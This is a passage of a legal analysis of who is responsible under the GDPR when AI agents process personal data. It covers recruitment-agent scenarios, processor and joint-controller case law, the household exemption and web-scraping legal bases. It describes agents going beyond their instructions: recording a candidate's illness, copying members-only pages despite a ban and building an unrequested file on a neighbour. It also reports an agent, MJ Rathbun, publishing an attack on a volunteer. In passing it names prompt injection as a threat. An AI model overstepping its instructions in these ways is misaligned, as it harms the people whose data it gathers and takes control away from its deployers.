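In version one of the recruitment example, the agent opened the candidate's public networking profile to compare dates. The firm is almost certainly the controller because it set the purpose and left the choice of sources open, as the company in the EDPB's example did with its marketing department and the Finnish religious community did with its preachers. The argument from choosing the agent also works well here, because the firm used an agent so that the agent would find suitable sources.

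Version three is harder, because the firm had told the agent to stay out of the association's members-only pages. The firm could argue that it determined the means and had excluded those pages from them.

The comparison with human staff suggests that this would fail. The EDPB presumes that an employee who processes personal data within the organisation's activities does so under its control. The exception is an employee who uses the data for their own purposes, and breaking a rule isn't enough to qualify. If the consultant had gone into the members-only pages herself to confirm the dates, she would have broken a rule but still been working towards the firm's purpose. The firm would most likely remain the controller, and the same reasoning applies to its agent.

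The firm's argument also fails on practical grounds. If a written ban were enough to avoid being the controller, every deployer could write a long list of bans and leave its agent technically free to ignore them. The EDPB reads the definition broadly to prevent that sort of evasion. A ban may still affect whether the firm was at fault, but that is a separate issue from whether it was the controller.

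### Off-purpose collection

In version two, the agent recorded the candidate's illness, which had nothing to do with the employment check. If the consultant had done this herself, out of private curiosity, the EDPB would treat her as a controller, with the liabilities that follow. It gives the example of an employee who takes personal data to set up a business. The employer might keep some responsibility if poor security had made the misuse possible, but the candidate would have an identifiable person to complain about. An agent can't become a controller in this way.

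This leaves room to argue that nobody determined the purpose. Under the definition the EDPB uses, a purpose is an outcome that someone intends or plans towards, and no one at the firm intended to record an illness. Because the test applies to each operation separately, the firm's control over the employment check doesn't automatically extend to the note. In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), the Court of Justice held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was not a controller for the stages of processing whose purposes and means it did not determine. And in *Google Spain*, *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Jehovan todistajat*, the processing served an aim of the organisation that denied being a controller.

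The argument has real support in the wording, but in each of its precedents responsibility passes to another party that had its own purpose. In *Fashion ID*, Facebook could answer for the later stages, and a rogue employee answers for their own misuse. Neither precedent is authority for the claim that no one is responsible.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, so an organisation that collects data without such a purpose breaks the law. If having no purpose meant there was no controller, an organisation would face less legal risk the less it thought about what its agent might gather. The law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the 2020 draft guidelines, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors*, notes that a company can be a controller even if it doesn't deliberately target personal data.

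An overzealous consultant is probably a better comparison than the rogue employee. She notes the illness because she thinks the firm might find it useful. She has misjudged what her employer wants, but she isn't pursuing a purpose of her own, so the EDPB's presumption that she acts under the firm's control still holds. An agent has no purposes of its own that the law recognises. When it exceeds its instructions during a task the firm gave it, using the firm's accounts and saving the result in the firm's files, it looks much more like the overzealous consultant than the curious one.

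A court would therefore probably find that the firm remained the controller. This reasoning depends more on the aim of leaving no gap in protection than on any decision the firm made about the candidate's health. It becomes weaker the further an agent moves from its task. For example, MJ Rathbun's research into Scott Shambaugh served no purpose that its operator admits to having, and it is harder to describe as a misjudged attempt to fix scientific software.

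The disagreement matters less once someone at the firm finds the note. Storage is a form of processing, so if the firm then keeps the note, a human has decided to process the information in it. The uncertainty is mostly about the time before that, which could be long if the note is in an agent's memory or in logs that nobody reads.

The answer would also change if the agent had followed instructions that an outsider hid in one of the web pages, an attack called prompt injection. The AEPD lists this among the threats that come from unauthorised processing. The attacker would then have chosen the purpose, so they would be the controller of any data they obtained and used, as the rogue employee is. The firm could still be held responsible for weak security that let the attack succeed.

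## When does the company that built or supplied the agent become responsible?

The previous section assumed that the recruitment firm ran the agent itself, but many firms will rent one. The supplier then handles the candidate's data on its own computers, often using a third company's model. Either the supplier or the model's owner may share the firm's responsibility or take over part of it.

A supplier normally starts as a processor, because it handles the data for its customer. It can become a controller by going beyond the customer's instructions, or by helping decide from the start why and how the agent processes personal data.

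### The processor's position

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between the customer and the supplier. The contract must set out the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of personal data and the categories of people concerned. Under Article 28(3)(a), the supplier may process the data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If the supplier thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the customer immediately.

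Article 29 applies the same rule to anyone who works under the authority of either company and has access to the data. For example, an engineer at the supplier may not look through candidates' files out of curiosity. Article 29 places no duty on the agent, so the supplier has to make sure its software follows the customer's instructions.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. It therefore needs its own lawful basis and has a controller's duties towards the candidate. It remains a processor for the rest of its work.

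The supplier may use other processors, known as sub-processors, which might include the developer whose model reads every page the agent opens and the cloud company that stores the logs. The customer must authorise sub-processors in writing, either by name or in general. If the authorisation is general, the supplier must tell the customer about planned changes so that the customer can object. Each sub-processor must accept the same data protection obligations as the supplier, and the supplier remains liable to the customer if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

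### When the customer gives only a goal

A consultant who types "verify this candidate's work history" into a rented agent has given a documented instruction if the service keeps the prompt. But the consultant has only given a purpose and hasn't specified which data to collect, a decision the EDPB reserves for the controller.

The contract can fill part of the gap. If it limits the service to applicants' employment records, the supplier knows what kind of data it may process and whose. The EDPB's guidelines also let a processor offer a predesigned service if it describes the service to the customer in detail and the customer actively approves it. For an agent, the description could list the tools, the kinds of source and what goes into memory, though not the individual pages. A customer that approves this description has told the supplier to run an agent that chooses within those limits.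 The agent in version one, which opened the candidate's public networking profile, would probably have stayed within them.

The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper that presents emerging thinking, is less reassuring for suppliers. In one scenario, a consultancy analyses the queries people type into its client's search application. The consultancy is a processor if it follows the client's instructions, but it could be a joint controller if those instructions are high-level and it uses a lot of its own judgement. Taken literally, this would cover almost every supplier of agents, because customers buy agents to give them high-level instructions.

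The comparison is imperfect, however, because a consultancy's staff exercise their judgement on the client's data, whereas nobody at the agent's supplier needs to know that the candidate exists. The supplier made its decisions earlier, when it wrote the agent's built-in instructions and chose its tools. The customer also made a decision when it gave the agent a goal and some freedom.

The AEPD's view that an agent's supplier is a processor implies that the agent's choices count as the customer's. That is reasonable if the supplier explained how the agent works, because the customer then knowingly let the agent make those choices. It is less convincing if the agent routinely searches social media and the supplier never mentioned this.

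A customer that sets only a vague goal can still be responsible as controller, because a controller can determine purposes and means without giving written instructions. The supplier may also be in breach of Article 28(3)(a) for processing data without adequate instructions.

### A processor that goes too far: NVSC

The closest authority on a processor that exceeds its role is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (*NVSC*, C-683/21). In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre to acquire a system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Someone claiming to represent the centre emailed a company, ITSS, to say the centre had chosen it to create an app. The centre's director received copies of later emails, and other employees wrote to ITSS about the questions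 the app would ask. The app's privacy policy named both organisations as controllers.

The app was available from 4 April to 26 May, and 3,802 people entered details such as their names, addresses, locations and identification numbers. The centre never signed a contract for the app, acquired it or authorised its release. On 15 May it asked ITSS to remove all mention of the centre, and in June it ended the purchasing process for lack of funds. The Lithuanian supervisory authority fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre argued that ITSS was the sole controller, while ITSS argued that it was only a processor.

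The Court held that the centre could be a controller even though it had not processed any data itself or agreed to the app's release. It had commissioned the app for its own objective, managing the pandemic, and had helped decide the questions it asked. The centre would not be the controller of the resulting processing if it had expressly objected before the app became available, which the Lithuanian court had to check. The request of 15 May came almost six weeks after the app became available, so it was too late to count as such an objection.

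The Court also held that an authority can fine a controller for its processor's operations, though only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The controller is not responsible in three situations:

- The processor acted for its own purposes.
- The processor handled the data in a way incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements that the controller had set.
- The processor handled the data in such a way that nobody could reasonably consider the controller to have consented.

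In all three, the processor counts as the controller under Article 28(10), so the data subjects still have someone to hold responsible.

*When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools* (Guild, 2024) describes the judgment as the Grand Chamber's first on responsibility for AI tools, although the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't appear in it. That reading is generous, because the case was about a questionnaire. The centre had helped write the app's questions and people typed in the answers, so no software chose which data to gather. But the Court's reasoning about when one organisation acts for another doesn't depend on the technology, so it should apply to agents too.

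### Applying the exceptions to an agent

The own-purposes exception clearly covers a supplier that uses a customer's data to train its next model, but it doesn't easily cover an agent's overreach. In version two, for example, the agent noted the candidate's illness, but the supplier had no use for that information.

Version three fits the exception for incompatible processing. Suppose the firm had entered its ban on the association's members-only pages in the service's settings, and the agent copied them anyway. On the wording of *NVSC*, the supplier would become the controller for the copying and the firm would not be responsible for it. A firm that runs its own agent is probably still the controller even if it banned the copying. The difference is defensible because a rented agent has a supplier that can be the controller instead.

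The supplier could reasonably reply that Article 28(10) covers a processor that breaks the law "by determining the purposes and means", and that a supplier whose software ignored a setting has arguably determined nothing. A court could treat the incident as a failure to follow instructions. The supplier would then be responsible as a processor, and the firm would remain the controller. The judgment's broader wording favours the firm, but the firm's case would be much weaker if its ban appeared only in a staff handbook that the supplier had never seen.

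For version two, much depends on what the supplier had told the firm. If the contract excluded health data, the note would be incompatible with the firm's arrangements. If the contract did not mention health data, the question would be whether the firm could reasonably be said to have consented. The firm would struggle to deny consent if it had bought an agent advertised as reading social media and saving anything relevant, or if it had seen similar notes before and kept using the service. No exception applies to version one, because the firm wanted the agent to look up employment dates.

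### Joint control and its limits

A supplier can also become a controller without exceeding its instructions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *NVSC* that two organisations can be joint controllers without a formal arrangement between them. Their separate decisions are enough if they complement each other and each has a tangible effect on the purposes and means of the processing. Each organisation must meet the definition of a controller in its own right. Their responsibility need not be equal, and how they share any compensation is a separate matter.

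*Fashion ID*, the case about the online shop's "Like" button, shows the limits of joint control. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, the shop had decisive influence over collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, which could not have happened without the button, and both companies benefited economically. The shop was therefore a joint controller for those two operations, but the law firm Arthur Cox notes that it was not one for earlier or later operations in the chain. A court would likewise have to consider separately an agent's search, its saving of the results and any later reuse.

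In *IAB Europe* (C-604/22), an organisation exercised control by setting technical standards, even though it had no direct access to the data its members processed. IAB Europe, a non-profit association for the digital advertising industry, created a framework that websites, data brokers and advertisers use to obtain people's consent and process their data lawfully (DLA Piper, 2024).

In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an industry association is a joint controller if it influences the processing of personal data for its own purposes and so helps to determine the purposes and means. IAB Europe's framework contained binding technical rules and detailed rules for storing and sharing consent records. But its joint control did not automatically extend to what websites and others later did with users' preferences for targeted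 advertising. A Belgian appeals court has since confirmed that IAB Europe is a joint controller for its framework, according to AdExchanger's *The Legality Of RTB In Europe Has Been Settled*.

*Russmedia* (C-492/23) concerned harmful data that a company had neither chosen nor known about. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and showed her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court found for the company, ruling that it merely hosted its users' content.

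According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an online marketplace is a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person the data is about or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless another exception applies. The EU's liability exemption for hosting services doesn't release it from these duties.

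The marketplace was a controller because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and helped determine how they appeared, even though it did not share the advertiser's malicious aim. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, points to terms of use that let the company copy, modify and pass on users' content. Woods thinks the reasoning could apply to other services with similar terms, but finds it unclear how many of these features a service must have. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating the judgment's value as a precedent, because the broad terms and the marketplace's design seem to have been decisive.

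As Woods explains, British courts may take account of EU judgments made after 2020 but don't have to follow them. This applies to *NVSC*, *IAB Europe* and *Russmedia*.

### Default settings, built-in tools and memory

Almost every supplier influences what its agent collects, but the controllers in these cases also exerted that influence for their own purposes. Earning an ordinary service fee probably doesn't count as such a purpose, because otherwise hardly any commercial processor could exist. In *Russmedia*, the Court relied on commercial purposes that went beyond providing a service to the advertiser.

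A default setting that the customer can change is weak evidence of joint control. A fixed setting gives the supplier more influence and is closer to the binding rules in *IAB Europe*. However, the cloud provider in the EDPB's example is a processor even though its service is largely fixed. Joint control depends on whether the supplier fixed the setting for its own benefit. The case for it is stronger when a supplier keeps an agent's memory for a year to build its own database than when it does so because customers want continuity.

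A supplier can also become responsible through the tools it builds in. Suppose it includes a partner's search service that sends candidates' names to the partner, and the partner pays the supplier for each query. This is close to *Fashion ID*, and the supplier could well be a joint controller for sending the names, though not for everything the partner does with them afterwards.

The ICO takes a broader view of joint control in its consultation paper. A developer may be a joint controller with the organisation that deploys its model, a processor for that organisation, or have no role in the processing because it only supplied the product. For many "closed-access" models, which customers can use but not inspect or fundamentally change, the ICO thinks the developer's earlier decisions partly determine how the model processes data. It expects joint control to be common and says that many companies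 that describe themselves as controller and processor may actually be joint controllers.

The ICO is concerned that a customer may be legally responsible for processing it can neither understand nor influence. It advises such a customer to get the missing information or identify who does have control. The advice is sensible, but a customer's lack of control doesn't prove that the supplier had a purpose of its own. British courts are likely to require such a purpose, because *Jehovan todistajat*, which is still part of British case law, also requires one.

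### The services an agent contacts

The supplier is rarely the only outside company involved. For other services, the AEPD first asks what role each service would have if a person used it, and classifies it by what the agent sends or receives.

| What the agent does | AEPD's example | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains non-personal information without identifying its user | Opening hours or the value of financial assets | None |
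| Sends non-personal information for processing without identifying its user | Translating a text | None |
| Sends non-personal information to a service that links it to the user in order to provide the service | Saving the context of the user's interactions | Processor |
| Sends personal data for processing within the organisation's own task | The same kinds of service, such as storage or translation | Processor |
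| Obtains personal data | An employee's billing information from a car rental agency | Separate controller |
| Passes personal data to another organisation | A clinic reporting the cost of treatment to an insurer | Depends on the relationship; a separate controller in this example |

Under this scheme, the networking site and the professional association are controllers of their own records, and the recruitment firm is responsible for what its agent takes from them. A search service is harder to classify, because it may look like a processor when it receives the candidate's name but has a purpose of its own if it keeps queries to improve its results. The AEPD tells controllers to watch for services that reuse data for retraining or security. It also warns against letting an agent consent automatically without some control, because this could create new legal relationships.

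The scheme works best when the organisation knows in advance which services its agent will use. Article 28 requires a contract with a processor, but an agent with a browser may find a translation website and paste in a candidate's reference before anyone has read the site's terms. The AEPD expects the controller to document the data flows and identify every third party's role, which is realistic only if the organisation limits the agent to services it has already checked.

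The supplier is often better placed to keep that record. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al.) argues that a supplier's basic compliance task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The paper mainly covers the EU's AI Act, which calls the supplier a "provider" and places separate obligations on the provider of the underlying model. A company can be a provider under that Act and a processor under the GDPR, so its AI Act duties don't determine whether it is a controller.

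Nannini and co-authors class recruitment agents as high-risk under the AI Act and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, after an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An inventory of the agent's data flows would already be useful under the GDPR, because a customer can't give meaningful instructions about flows it doesn't know exist.

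### Three ways to supply the recruitment agent

Suppose first that the firm downloads a model and runs the whole agent on its own computers. The ICO accepts that a developer may have no role if it has only produced the software. The firm is then probably the controller in all three versions of the example, and there is no processor to which responsibility could shift under *NVSC*. The developer might still face a product liability claim. The AEPD says that a fully local agent needs no further analysis of responsibility, but an agent that opens a networking site is not fully local in the AEPD's sense, so the firm would still have to work out the role of each service the agent contacts.

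If the firm rents the agent, the supplier is normally a processor and the model's developer a sub-processor. The candidate can still complain about the firm. To shift responsibility to the supplier, the firm would have to show that one of the *NVSC* exceptions applied. Most of the evidence would be in the supplier's logs. Article 28 requires a processor to give its customer the information needed to demonstrate compliance with that article, but the logs are useful only if the supplier recorded which pages the agent opened and which instructions were in force.

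The supplier's responsibility changes if it keeps the data the agent collected and uses it to improve the product. The ICO discusses a similar scenario involving data that people enter into a customised model, and treats later training on that data as a different purpose, outside the customer's original instructions. A supplier that was a processor may use the data only if the customer agrees to transfer it, and each company then acts as a separate controller. If the two were joint controllers for the earlier work, the supplier alone is the controller for the training, and they need a data-sharing arrangement.

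The firm would need a lawful basis for handing over the candidate's data, and the supplier would need one for training on it. To share or train on the note about her illness, they would also need one of the GDPR's exceptions for special category data, such as explicit consent, which she is unlikely to have given. A supplier that reused the data secretly would fall within the own-purposes exception, but a firm that had accepted terms permitting the reuse could hardly claim it had not consented.

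Under *Fashion ID*, being the controller for the training doesn't automatically make the supplier a controller for the original collection. It could become one if its wish for training data affected what the agent gathered, because it would then be influencing the collection for its own purposes. For example, the agent might save whole social media profiles when the firm needed only employment dates. After *Russmedia*, the supplier would have a poor defence if it argued that nobody there had wanted to know about this candidate's illness.

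## Who answers for an agent run by a private person?

Anyone can subscribe to an AI agent, or install free software such as OpenClaw at home, and use it to look people up. A recruitment firm whose agent records a candidate's illness is probably the controller of that data, but if a private user's agent records a friend's illness, there may be no controller, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activity. The AEPD's guidance on agents doesn't cover domestic use, so most of the relevant law comes from older cases about websites, cameras and door-to-door preaching.

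### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR doesn't apply when a natural person (a human being, not a company) processes personal data in the course of "a purely personal or household activity". An exempt user needs no lawful basis, doesn't have to tell anyone about the data, and may keep it indefinitely. The special rules on health data don't apply either.

Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial work. A self-employed recruiter who checks candidates from home is therefore not exempt. The recital's examples of personal activity include correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking. The GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that "provide the means" for such activities, so a user can be exempt while the company that hosts the agent is not. Recital 18 of the UK GDPR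 has the same wording.

The European Commission first proposed the household exemption in 1990, and *Home is where the heart is* (van de Sloot, 2023) traces two reasons for it through the drafts. The Commission, which had electronic diaries in mind, thought private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy. It also regarded household activities as part of the user's own private life. The first reason is much weaker for an agent that can search the web for everything about a person, but the second still applies.

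### *Lindqvist* and *Ryneš*

Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice set the main limits. In *Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), case C-101/01, a volunteer catechist in a Swedish parish made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described 18 colleagues, including some of their names, telephone numbers and hobbies, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist took the pages down when she learned some colleagues disliked them. A Swedish court still fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450 according to the EU Court's press release, *The Court rules for the first time on the scope* (2003).

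On her appeal, the Swedish court asked the Court of Justice whether the exemption covered her. The Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only activities within people's private or family life, which was "clearly not the case" when someone published data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could see it. It made no difference that she was unpaid and meant no harm.

*František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), case C-212/13, concerned camera footage that only the camera's owner could access. After several years of attacks on his family and home, Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and it overwrote old footage when the disk was full. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording made it possible to identify two suspects, one of whom questioned whether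 the camera was legal. The Czech regulator found that Ryneš had broken data protection law by filming passers-by without their consent and without informing them.

The Court held that he was not exempt, because the activity had to be "purely" personal and a camera that covered even part of a public space was "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner. Data protection law therefore applied to the filming but did not automatically make it illegal. The Court added that the law could take account of his legitimate interest in protecting his family and property.

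The Court decided both cases under the 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced. Governments had proposed a broader exemption during the GDPR negotiations, but according to van Alsenoy's *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* (2016), the final compromise kept the directive's wording and changed only the recital. Van de Sloot argues that the GDPR may still have overruled *Lindqvist*, because legislators rejected amendments that would have written its test into the text. That inference is weak because the article itself did not change. Ireland's Data Protection Commission still treats the exemption as lost once the data are "made publicly available" (*What is the household exemption?*).

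### A gift for a friend

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest a birthday present for a friend, and the agent reads the friend's public social media posts. Choosing a present is ordinarily a personal activity, but the posts are public, and *Ryneš* could mean that nobody who gathers data from a public place is exempt from data protection law.

Van de Sloot points out this reading would leave almost nothing of the exemption, because people fill their diaries and emails with what they have seen in public. Regulators have avoided this reading. The EDPB says the exemption covers a tourist who films a holiday and shows the video only to friends and family. Its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, did not rule out the exemption for individuals who collect data from open databases for personal use. An Advocate General in *Google Spain* suggested the exemption could cover a private person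 reading a newspaper on a tablet.

The user is therefore almost certainly exempt, even if the agent also notes that the friend is ill. That note would go beyond what the user asked for, but the exemption depends on whether the activity is personal, so the user's instructions matter much less than a firm's would.

### A file on a neighbour

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a neighbour has applied for planning permission. The agent finds the application and keeps checking. After a few months, its memory holds the neighbour's employer, social media posts and the dates when the house seemed empty, none of which the user asked it to collect.

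If the agent also uses a doorbell camera that films the street, *Ryneš* applies directly. If the agent reads only websites, the user could argue that a web page is not a public space in the sense the Court meant. Only Ryneš could see his recordings, so it may not help the user that nobody else sees the file.

In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat*, Finnish preachers kept information about strangers for later use, and their religious community was a joint controller of their notes. The Court held that the preachers were not exempt because preaching is outward-looking and they passed some of the data to their congregations. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether someone who only keeps a private file is exempt.

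In 2013 the Working Party suggested five factors for deciding borderline cases, none of them decisive. Van de Sloot lists them:

- whether the data reach an indefinite number of people
- whether they concern people with no personal or household relationship to the user
- whether the scale and frequency suggest professional or full-time activity
- whether several people are acting together in an organised way
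- whether the processing could harm people, including by intruding on their privacy

The first and fourth favour the user, who acts alone and shares nothing, while the second and fifth favour the neighbour. The third is harder to apply to software, because an agent can check on someone every hour while its user spends no time on it. A regulator concerned with the effect on the neighbour would presumably count the agent's hours. Latvia's law on home video surveillance supports this view, since it denies the exemption to anyone who uses "technical aids" to structure the information.

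The file probably falls outside the exemption, though a camera pointed at the neighbour's door would be a clearer case. A single search about a new neighbour would probably fall within the exemption. A user who is not exempt could still try to claim a legitimate interest in keeping the file, as Ryneš could, but a planning question would hardly justify recording when the house is empty.

### Losing the exemption by accident

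The user in the last example wanted one planning record, and the agent did the rest without being asked. That matters only if the exemption depends on what the user intended rather than on what happened.

The Court's wording supports both answers. In *Jehovan todistajat* it held that an activity is not purely personal if its "purpose" is to make data available to an unrestricted number of people. This helps a user whose agent publishes something unexpectedly, because publication was not the user's purpose. But the Court also held that an activity is not purely personal if it extends "even partially" to a public space, and it did not mention purpose there.

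The Advocate General in *Ryneš* rejected a test based on intention. Van de Sloot quotes his reasoning that a person's subjective purpose can't be verified from outside and is irrelevant to the people whose data are affected. The drafting history gives this some support, because legislators changed the exemption from personal "purposes" to personal "activities" before adopting the directive. But an Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the Court, and the legislators never explained the change.

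*Lindqvist* and *Ryneš* show that good motives don't preserve the exemption, but they are poor precedents for an accident, because Lindqvist put the pages online herself and Ryneš installed the camera himself. A user whose agent publishes a file may not have chosen to publish anything.

A court would probably look at what the user set the agent up to do. If the user gave it a public account and let it decide what to post, publication was part of the user's activity, even if the user did not expect what a particular post contained. If the agent could only search and take private notes, and a hacker put the notes online, the user's activity was still private. Faulty settings that expose data fall between these cases. The Dutch data protection authority has warned that an OpenClaw user can expose personal data to the public without realising it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags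 open-source AI agents as a Trojan Horse for hackers* (2026). Because the Court reads the exemption narrowly, that user would more likely lose it than keep it.

Even then, the user would have a controller's duties only if the law attributed the agent's decisions to them. Attribution is easier to argue if the user finds out about the file and leaves it online.

### The operator of MJ Rathbun

An anonymous operator ran MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that researched Scott Shambaugh and published an attack on him. Nobody has publicly established where the operator lives, so it is unclear whether the GDPR or the UK GDPR applies. Shambaugh found a few clues but chose not to share them. If the operator is in the EU or the UK, the first question is whether the project was purely personal.

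The operator could say that this was an unpaid experiment with no employer or customer. But Lindqvist's pages were unpaid too, and she lost the exemption because anyone could read them. Anyone could also read the attack on Shambaugh. Even if the operator never ordered or read the post, its publication followed from the agent's instructions to blog and to "document engagement on GitHub". An agent's engagement on GitHub is largely with named people, so a blog about it was bound to contain personal data.

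The exemption therefore almost certainly doesn't cover the post. It probably doesn't cover the research either, since the agent seems to have done it to publish the results.

The operator would also have to be the controller. The agent's coding task is a weak basis for finding this, but its blog is a better one. The operator decided that the agent should write publicly about its dealings with other people and left the content open, much as the Finnish religious community encouraged preaching and left note-taking to its members. Attacking a volunteer is a bad way to document a rejected code change, but it is closer to the blog's purpose than to fixing bugs. A court would probably find that the operator was the controller for the post, but it is less clear that it would find the same for the wider web search.

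The operator also left the post online after learning of the complaints, which strengthens the case against them. They could still invoke freedom of expression, which national courts must weigh against privacy under *Lindqvist*, but the false details in the post would count against them. None of this helps Shambaugh much while the operator remains anonymous, so some reformers want operators to be traceable.

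### Who remains when the user is exempt

If a company hosts the agent, Recital 18 keeps the company's own processing, such as any training on the friend's posts, within the GDPR. The Working Party took the same view of social networks, whose duties continue even when their users are exempt.

A supplier that only stores the agent's memory for the user would normally be a processor, but van de Sloot points out that it would have no controller to serve. A processor must report a data breach to the controller, which here would mean telling an exempt user who has no duty to act on it. A friend who wanted the agent's notes deleted would also have no controller to ask.

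A regulator might treat the supplier as a controller, especially if the supplier decided what the agent remembers and the user couldn't change that. The regulator would still have to show that the supplier had its own purpose. According to van de Sloot, the recital also leaves open how far a company that would have been a joint controller is responsible for what an exempt user does.

With open-source software, there may be no supplier that handles the data. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, but it often sends what it reads to a model hosted elsewhere. The company that runs the model then has duties for the data it receives. If the model also runs at home and the user is exempt from the GDPR, nobody is responsible under that law for what the agent collects.

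The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned about OpenClaw and similar agents on 12 February 2026. PPC Land reports that the AP urged users and organisations to keep them off any system that holds sensitive or confidential data, and asked parents to check whether their children had installed one. About a fifth of the available plug-ins appeared to contain malware, and the agents were vulnerable to prompt injection. The AP was mainly concerned with agents that leak their users' data, not with agents that research other people.

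According to PPC Land, the AP also said that organisations and individual users remain responsible for complying with the GDPR, whether or not the software is open source. This is correct for organisations but, taken literally, too broad for individuals, because an exempt user has no duties under the GDPR.

The Dutch government has been more hesitant to say who is responsible. On 29 April, State Secretary Aerdts told a member of parliament that one risk of autonomous assistants is that it may no longer be clear who is responsible for their actions. The published answer, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), describes what the EU's AI Act requires of such systems and repeats the AP's advice to keep OpenClaw away from sensitive data. Neither gives the neighbour anyone to complain to about a file on a private computer. If the exemption covers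 the file, any claim the neighbour brings must be based on tort or other law outside the GDPR.

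## When may an agent collect personal data from websites?

The GDPR has no general exception for information that anyone can read online. A recruitment firm whose agent opens a candidate's public profile is processing her personal data and needs a legal basis, just as it does for her CV. The firm is probably the controller even if nobody there chose the page, so it also has a controller's other duties towards her.

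These duties protect the people described on a web page. The website's operator has separate rights, mainly under contract and computer-misuse law, and an agent can respect one party's rights while violating the other's.

### Bulk crawling and single pages

Regulators have written mostly about *scraping*, the automated extraction and storage of information from websites. The latest European text is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted on 7 July and opened to comments until 30 October. The draft covers only private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, so it doesn't directly address an agent that looks something up for a task. But most of it interprets GDPR articles that apply to both kinds of collection.

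The draft distinguishes targeted scraping, which follows criteria such as a topic or a list of sites, from untargeted scraping, in which software follows whatever links it finds. The same tool can do either, depending on how restrictive the criteria are. An agent that checks one candidate's work history starts with targeted scraping, but its scraping becomes less targeted if it moves from her profile to her colleagues' profiles and then to a discussion they all joined. The EDPB warns that a controller may have limited knowledge of what untargeted scraping collects, and the same applies to a firm whose agent goes beyond its original target.

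The GDPR sets no minimum amount of personal data, so opening a single page with someone's name on it is processing. Scale does affect how some duties apply. A company that scrapes millions of pages intrudes on far more people, which makes its collection harder to justify, but it may not have to notify each of them. A firm that reads five pages about one candidate can usually notify her by email.

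### A legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the possible legal bases. The EDPB thinks consent is unlikely to work for scrapers, which have no contact with the people concerned. Posting information publicly does not count as consent to its collection, and neither does running a website without a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. A recruitment firm could ask its candidate for consent, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

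The firm would more likely rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). To do so, it must meet three conditions.

A **legitimate interest** must be lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. Checking that an applicant held the jobs she lists qualifies, but gathering facts about her in case they become useful does not.

**Necessity.** The collection must help achieve the purpose, and there must be no equally effective but less intrusive way to do so. The firm could telephone her current employer instead, but that would reveal that she is looking for another job. Reading a public profile is arguably less intrusive.

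**Balancing.** The interests and rights of the person whose data the agent collects must not outweigh the firm's interest. The EDPB considers how sensitive the data are, what the consequences might be and what the person could reasonably expect. People who make information visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to process it. For example, many people put their work history on a professional networking site so that recruiters will see it.

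In version one of the recruitment example, where the agent compares the dates on the candidate's public profile with her CV, the firm should meet all three conditions. In version two, the note about her illness fails the necessity condition because it doesn't help show whether she held the jobs.

Version three, where the agent copies the candidate's past posts from an association's members-only pages, is a closer case but would probably fail. The dates are relevant and not very sensitive. But the candidate would expect only other members to see them, and the EDPB suggests excluding pages that require a login as one way to reduce the impact on people. The firm would also have to explain why the public profile wasn't enough.

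The controller must identify its legal basis before it collects anything. A firm can do this for a whole category of checks, such as reading employment dates on public professional profiles, and let its agent work within that category. The AEPD adds that an organisation needs no new basis if an agent only takes over a task that staff used to do with the same services, but any additional processing needs its own basis. Version one therefore changes little if the firm's consultants already looked up profiles by hand, but the firm will not have assessed a source it didn't expect the agent to use.

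### Purpose and data minimisation

The AEPD points out that using an agent is not a purpose in itself, so "running our recruitment assistant" wouldn't count as the specified purpose the GDPR requires. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO advises organisations to define a purpose for each stage of the processing instead of writing one broad statement to cover every possible use. For example, the recruitment firm might let its agent search for employment dates, and store results only to record discrepancies.

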